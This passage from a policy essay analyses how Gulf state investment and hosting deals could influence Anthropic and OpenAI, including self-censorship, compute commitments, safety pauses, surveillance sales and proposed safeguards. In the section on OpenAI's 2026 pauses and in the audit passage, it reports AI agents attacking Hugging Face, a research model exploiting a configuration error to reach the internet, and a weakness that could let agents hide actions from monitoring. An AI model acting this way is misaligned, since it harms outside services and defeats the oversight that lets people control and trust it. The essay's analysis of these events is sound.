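However, a fund that punishes a lab also damages its own investment, and MGX had a paper gain of roughly $20 billion on Anthropic to protect. MGX also owns shares in OpenAI and xAI, so it gains less than a single-company investor would if one lab overtakes the others, and it would lose heavily from an accident that hurt the whole industry. In principle, this spread of holdings gives MGX a reason to favour caution, but it also makes it easier for MGX to withdraw from any one lab.

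### A host state's hold over a site

Economists who study foreign investment describe an "obsolescing bargain". A company has the most leverage before it builds, while the host government still wants the project. Once the company has spent the money, it can't move what it built, and the government can demand better terms.

G42 is providing much of the construction money for Stargate UAE, so part of the sunk cost is the host's own. OpenAI is exposed through any rent it has promised to pay and through customers who need computing inside the country. If Emirati officials asked for a user's records, or for a model that OpenAI considered too dangerous to keep there, and OpenAI refused, the state could withhold permits or power. OpenAI might then comply to avoid losing the site and those customers.

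The UAE is not known to have cut off a lab's service. The best example of a government doing so comes from the United States, where an export order in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable its two newest models the same day. Fortune (2026) observed that investors now had to consider a government willing to switch off the company's flagship product overnight. A lab can hardly refuse when a government threatens criminal penalties, and the UAE has similar legal power over the companies on its territory.

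OpenAI could absorb the loss of a small site, but the state's hold on OpenAI will grow if the cluster reaches a gigawatt and more ministries rely on it. OpenAI should therefore settle what officials may demand, and when it may leave, before the site opens.

### Self-censorship on chips and human rights

A lab might stop criticising a government that funds it, or stop opposing chip sales to that government, while continuing to criticise others. The public would lose a well-informed critic, and the reason would be hard to prove because silence leaves little evidence. Comparing what the labs said before and after the money arrived would partly test for this.

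| Date | Anthropic's public position | Gulf investors it had taken money from |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Democracies should set the terms for powerful AI | None |
| April 2025 | Supports the diffusion rule, which would have capped chips for the UAE | None |
| January 2026 | Warns that undemocratic states could seize large data centres on their territory | QIA |
| May 2026 | Wants democracies to lead in AI, with China as the main example of an authoritarian state | QIA and MGX |

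The table leaves out Mubadala's purchase of FTX's shares in 2024, because that money did not go to Anthropic.

The January warning comes from Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He considered such states less dangerous than China and did not name the Gulf monarchies, but the warning plainly applies to them. He also argued that AI could make any autocracy worse. Today's rulers depend on people who sometimes refuse orders, but "AI-enabled autocracies would not have such limits", he wrote in a passage Platformer quoted.

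The policy paper Anthropic published in May says much less about the Gulf. Biddle points out that it describes censorship and repression in China but does not mention Abu Dhabi's stake in the company. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told him that the stake suggests Anthropic's case against authoritarianism is "a cynical policy position". But Tokson mostly agrees with Anthropic about restricting chip exports to China.

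Anthropic did not soften its position on China, but that position was easier to keep because China isn't an investor. On the Gulf, the company went from defending a rule that would have capped the UAE's supply of chips to saying little. It is not known to have objected publicly in July 2026, when Washington let G42 buy advanced chips without a licence.

Anthropic's quietness has other plausible causes. The Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule before Anthropic decided to seek Gulf capital, so Anthropic no longer had a rule to defend. By July, it had just emerged from its own dispute with the Commerce Department and had good reason to avoid another. The comparison is consistent with self-censorship but can't establish it.

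The test works less well for OpenAI, which favoured cooperation with the UAE before it had Emirati shareholders. In WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026), Rod Solaimani, who leads OpenAI's policy work in the region, dates talks with Emirati officials to 2023. OpenAI announced its first partnership with G42 that October, a year before MGX bought any shares. In a Washington Post opinion article in July 2024, Altman called for democratic AI and named Russia and China as the threats. OpenAI's 2025 definition of democratically aligned countries was very broad, as McKay reported.

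OpenAI's views show no clear reversal that Gulf money could explain, though the hope of getting that money could have shaped them from the start. In November 2026, Altman credited Abu Dhabi and the UAE with "a bold, global standard" for using AI in the public and private sectors, according to Gulf News. Praise at a signing ceremony is weak evidence of influence, because executives compliment most large customers.

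A more convincing study would count each lab's statements about the Gulf over time in blog posts, testimony and lobbying, then compare the trend with Google's, since Google can pay for its AI from its own profits. If only the labs that took Gulf money began to say less about the Gulf, the money would be a more likely cause.

### Fixed payments and the cost of a pause

Labs rent much of their computing capacity under contracts that require payment whether or not they use it. If a lab pauses training or delays a release because a model seems dangerous, it loses progress or revenue but still owes those payments, which gives its managers a reason to keep the pause or delay short.

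Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of these contracts, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Across all its purchase and lease contracts, it owes $69.8 billion within a year, or about $1.3 billion a week. If OpenAI spread its planned $856 billion of computing costs evenly over the five years to 2030, it would pay about $3.3 billion a week.

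Foreign states account for very little of this. The first phase of Stargate UAE would cost an estimated $1.5 billion a year, or about $29 million a week, which is less than 1% of OpenAI's weekly average. The site is meant mainly for running finished models, so it could stay in use during a pause in training. It would be left idle if OpenAI withdrew a released model and had no other to run in its place.

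#### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, the first time after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It stopped reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

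In September a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

OpenAI said the security work after the first incident had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company accepted the expense, delays and extra computing shortly before and during its attempt to raise at least $30 billion, a target it later cut to $20 billion.

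The pauses are good evidence that a lab with huge commitments can stop, at least temporarily. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, saw the August pause as a positive sign and argued that labs should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. It also reports that several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

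But stopping part of the work for a few weeks is much easier than delaying a product for a year. During the August pause, OpenAI continued its other research and its work on customer products, according to Fortune (2026). At $3.3 billion a week, leaving every chip idle for 11 days would waste about $5.2 billion, but OpenAI lost far less because it could use most of its capacity for other work. It also had selfish reasons to repair systems that its own agents could escape.

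Neither pause tested the effect of foreign states, because Stargate UAE was not yet in service and OpenAI did not have to withdraw a model from a state customer. A harder test would come if OpenAI found a serious danger in a model that ADNOC was using, and OpenAI had no safe substitute ready.

For now, competition probably gives labs a stronger reason to keep developing AI than any foreign contract does. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will allow outside evaluations regardless of what other labs do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. He also writes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI.

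### Sales to states that monitor their critics

A model that can read millions of messages could help a government find its critics. The labs forbid this use, but they may not detect it, and they may hesitate to cut off a government customer whose rulers also control one of their investors.

The UAE has a motive for surveillance and a record of it. Freedom House, an American group, scores the country 18 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. Biddle also cites a US State Department report that found credible accounts of disappearances and of repression of people in other countries. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was spying on people through the messaging app ToTok. Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, later tied the app to Sheikh Tahnoun through G42. A G42 engineer told WIRED that AI had analysed the app's chats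 for anything the government found suspicious.

G42 and MGX may now use Anthropic's models too. Biddle found internet records suggesting that both had set up their systems to give staff access to tools such as Claude. This could easily be ordinary office use, and he reports no surveillance with Claude. But an organisation linked to past surveillance may be Anthropic's customer as well as a founding partner in one of its investors.

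The best evidence that a lab will enforce its rules against a government is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which cost Anthropic federal business. Altman told OpenAI's staff that their company would push for the same limits in its own negotiations, according to Fortune (2026). The dispute was public, and workers at rival companies signed letters supporting Anthropic. Employees and journalists in the UAE have much less freedom to expose a similar government demand.

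OpenAI has enforced its surveillance rules abroad, but in cases where it had less to lose. In October 2025 it reported banning accounts with suspected links to Chinese government bodies after their users asked for help with tools to monitor social media. No similar ban on an agency in a partner country is publicly known. Either no agency has broken the rules, or OpenAI has not noticed, or it has dealt with the matter privately.

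The known Emirati uses, such as checking food imports, are fairly harmless, which supports the case for these sales. Refusing to sell might also do little to prevent repression, because a determined government could use an open model instead, but that doesn't justify a lab helping with it.

### One exception at a time

A company can gradually abandon a principle without deciding to. It makes one exception for a good reason, then compares the next proposal with that exception rather than with the original principle. Each step looks small, but the company may end up in a position it would have rejected at the start.

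Anthropic's dealings with the Gulf partly fit this pattern. In 2024 it ruled out Saudi buyers for FTX's stake in the company, but not an Abu Dhabi fund. The next year Anthropic itself sought money from the UAE and Qatar. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," Amodei told staff, according to The American Bazaar. MGX joined Anthropic's funding rounds in February and May 2026.

OpenAI instead widened the meaning of "democratic values." It described OpenAI for Countries as "rooted in" those values in the same announcement that made the UAE the program's first partner. If a hereditary monarchy can qualify, it is hard to say which potential customers the principle would exclude.

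*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a post whose author argues that Anthropic's leaders have broken or quietly dropped safety commitments, and doubts that the company's governance would hold under real pressure. This is a hostile reading, and the summary covers lobbying and other matters besides foreign money.

However, a company may relax a rule because it has judged the rule too strict, not because its commitment is weakening. Anthropic has also kept one important limit, as it has announced no data centre in the Gulf. Renting part of G42's campus would be the most obvious next exception. Outsiders know Anthropic's reasoning only because someone leaked the memo. If Anthropic published what it would refuse, such as frontier training in the Gulf or a board seat for a state fund, the public could tell a considered change from a gradual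 retreat.

### What foreign money can do for a safety mission

State funds can make a lab less dependent on a few American technology companies, such as Amazon, which is Anthropic's shareholder, supplier and competitor. Amazon's chief executive reported the jailbreak that led to the June export order, so an American investor can cause a lab serious trouble too. Resource dependence theory predicts that a company in this position will look for more suppliers. But Gulf investment does not change the labs' reliance on American companies for most of their chips and cloud services.

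Gulf capital may also help keep a safety-minded lab at the frontier, where it can study the most capable models and influence industry standards. This argument is strongest if the lab would fall behind without the money and behaves better than the companies that would replace it. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits for the Pentagon is evidence that it behaves better. In hindsight, it is doubtful that Anthropic would have fallen behind, because when it went public it still held most of the money it had raised. More money for every lab could also speed up the race.

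A lab may influence how a partner state uses AI. Abu Dhabi's food-import system leaves final decisions to officials, and the red lines in OpenAI's localisation policy apply to every deployment. These are useful standards, but we don't know whether OpenAI or the Abu Dhabi government insisted on the food-import safeguards. Washington got G42 to remove Chinese equipment because it controlled chips that G42 could not easily replace. A lab has less leverage if the state can buy a similar model from a competitor.

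### Which safeguards would help

| Safeguard | What it would help prevent | What it would miss | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Formal influence over shareholder decisions | Hopes for the next round | Anthropic sells them mainly to technology partners |
| Cap on any one state | Dependence on one ruling family | Pressure from other investors | Neither lab is known to have one |
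| Disclosure | Secret links between investment and contracts | Pressure that leaves no record | Most amounts and contract terms are secret |
| Independent audit | Hidden misuse and weak security | Uses the auditor can't inspect | No public audit of a Gulf customer |
| Right to withdraw service | Misuse, and a host state's hold | A lab's reluctance to use it | Contract terms are secret |

Non-voting shares would add the least protection against investor influence. Anthropic's founders already hold most of the votes, and at OpenAI only the Foundation appoints directors. Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares generally gain a vote when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to International Business Times.

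A cap on each state's share would deal more directly with the next funding round. If OpenAI had limited each state to 10% of the $30 billion round it first planned, Emirati funds could have contributed at most $3 billion instead of the $10 billion they discussed. OpenAI would have had to find the other $7 billion elsewhere or accept a smaller round. A cap should count MGX, Mubadala and other Abu Dhabi funds together, or the emirate could divide its money among them. Similar caps should apply to revenue and computing capacity, since a state could otherwise gain the same influence by buying the lab's services or hosting its computing.

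Disclosure takes little effort and would help outsiders apply the other safeguards. Each lab could publish each state's shareholding, any side agreements, and the main terms of its contracts with that state. Some prices may need to stay private.

Audits can find problems that a company has missed. In a 2026 pilot review, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched all vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. An auditor of a state customer would need similar access to records in the host country, and enough independence to publish findings that embarrassed both the government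 and the lab.

The right to withdraw service matters most when other safeguards fail, but it has to come with financial protection, because a lab that still owed years of rent would hesitate to switch off a model. The contract could let the lab suspend a model for safety reasons or serious misuse without a penalty, and reduce its rent while an auditor investigates. The customer would reasonably want continuity, so the lab could provide an older, safer model in cases that don't involve misuse.
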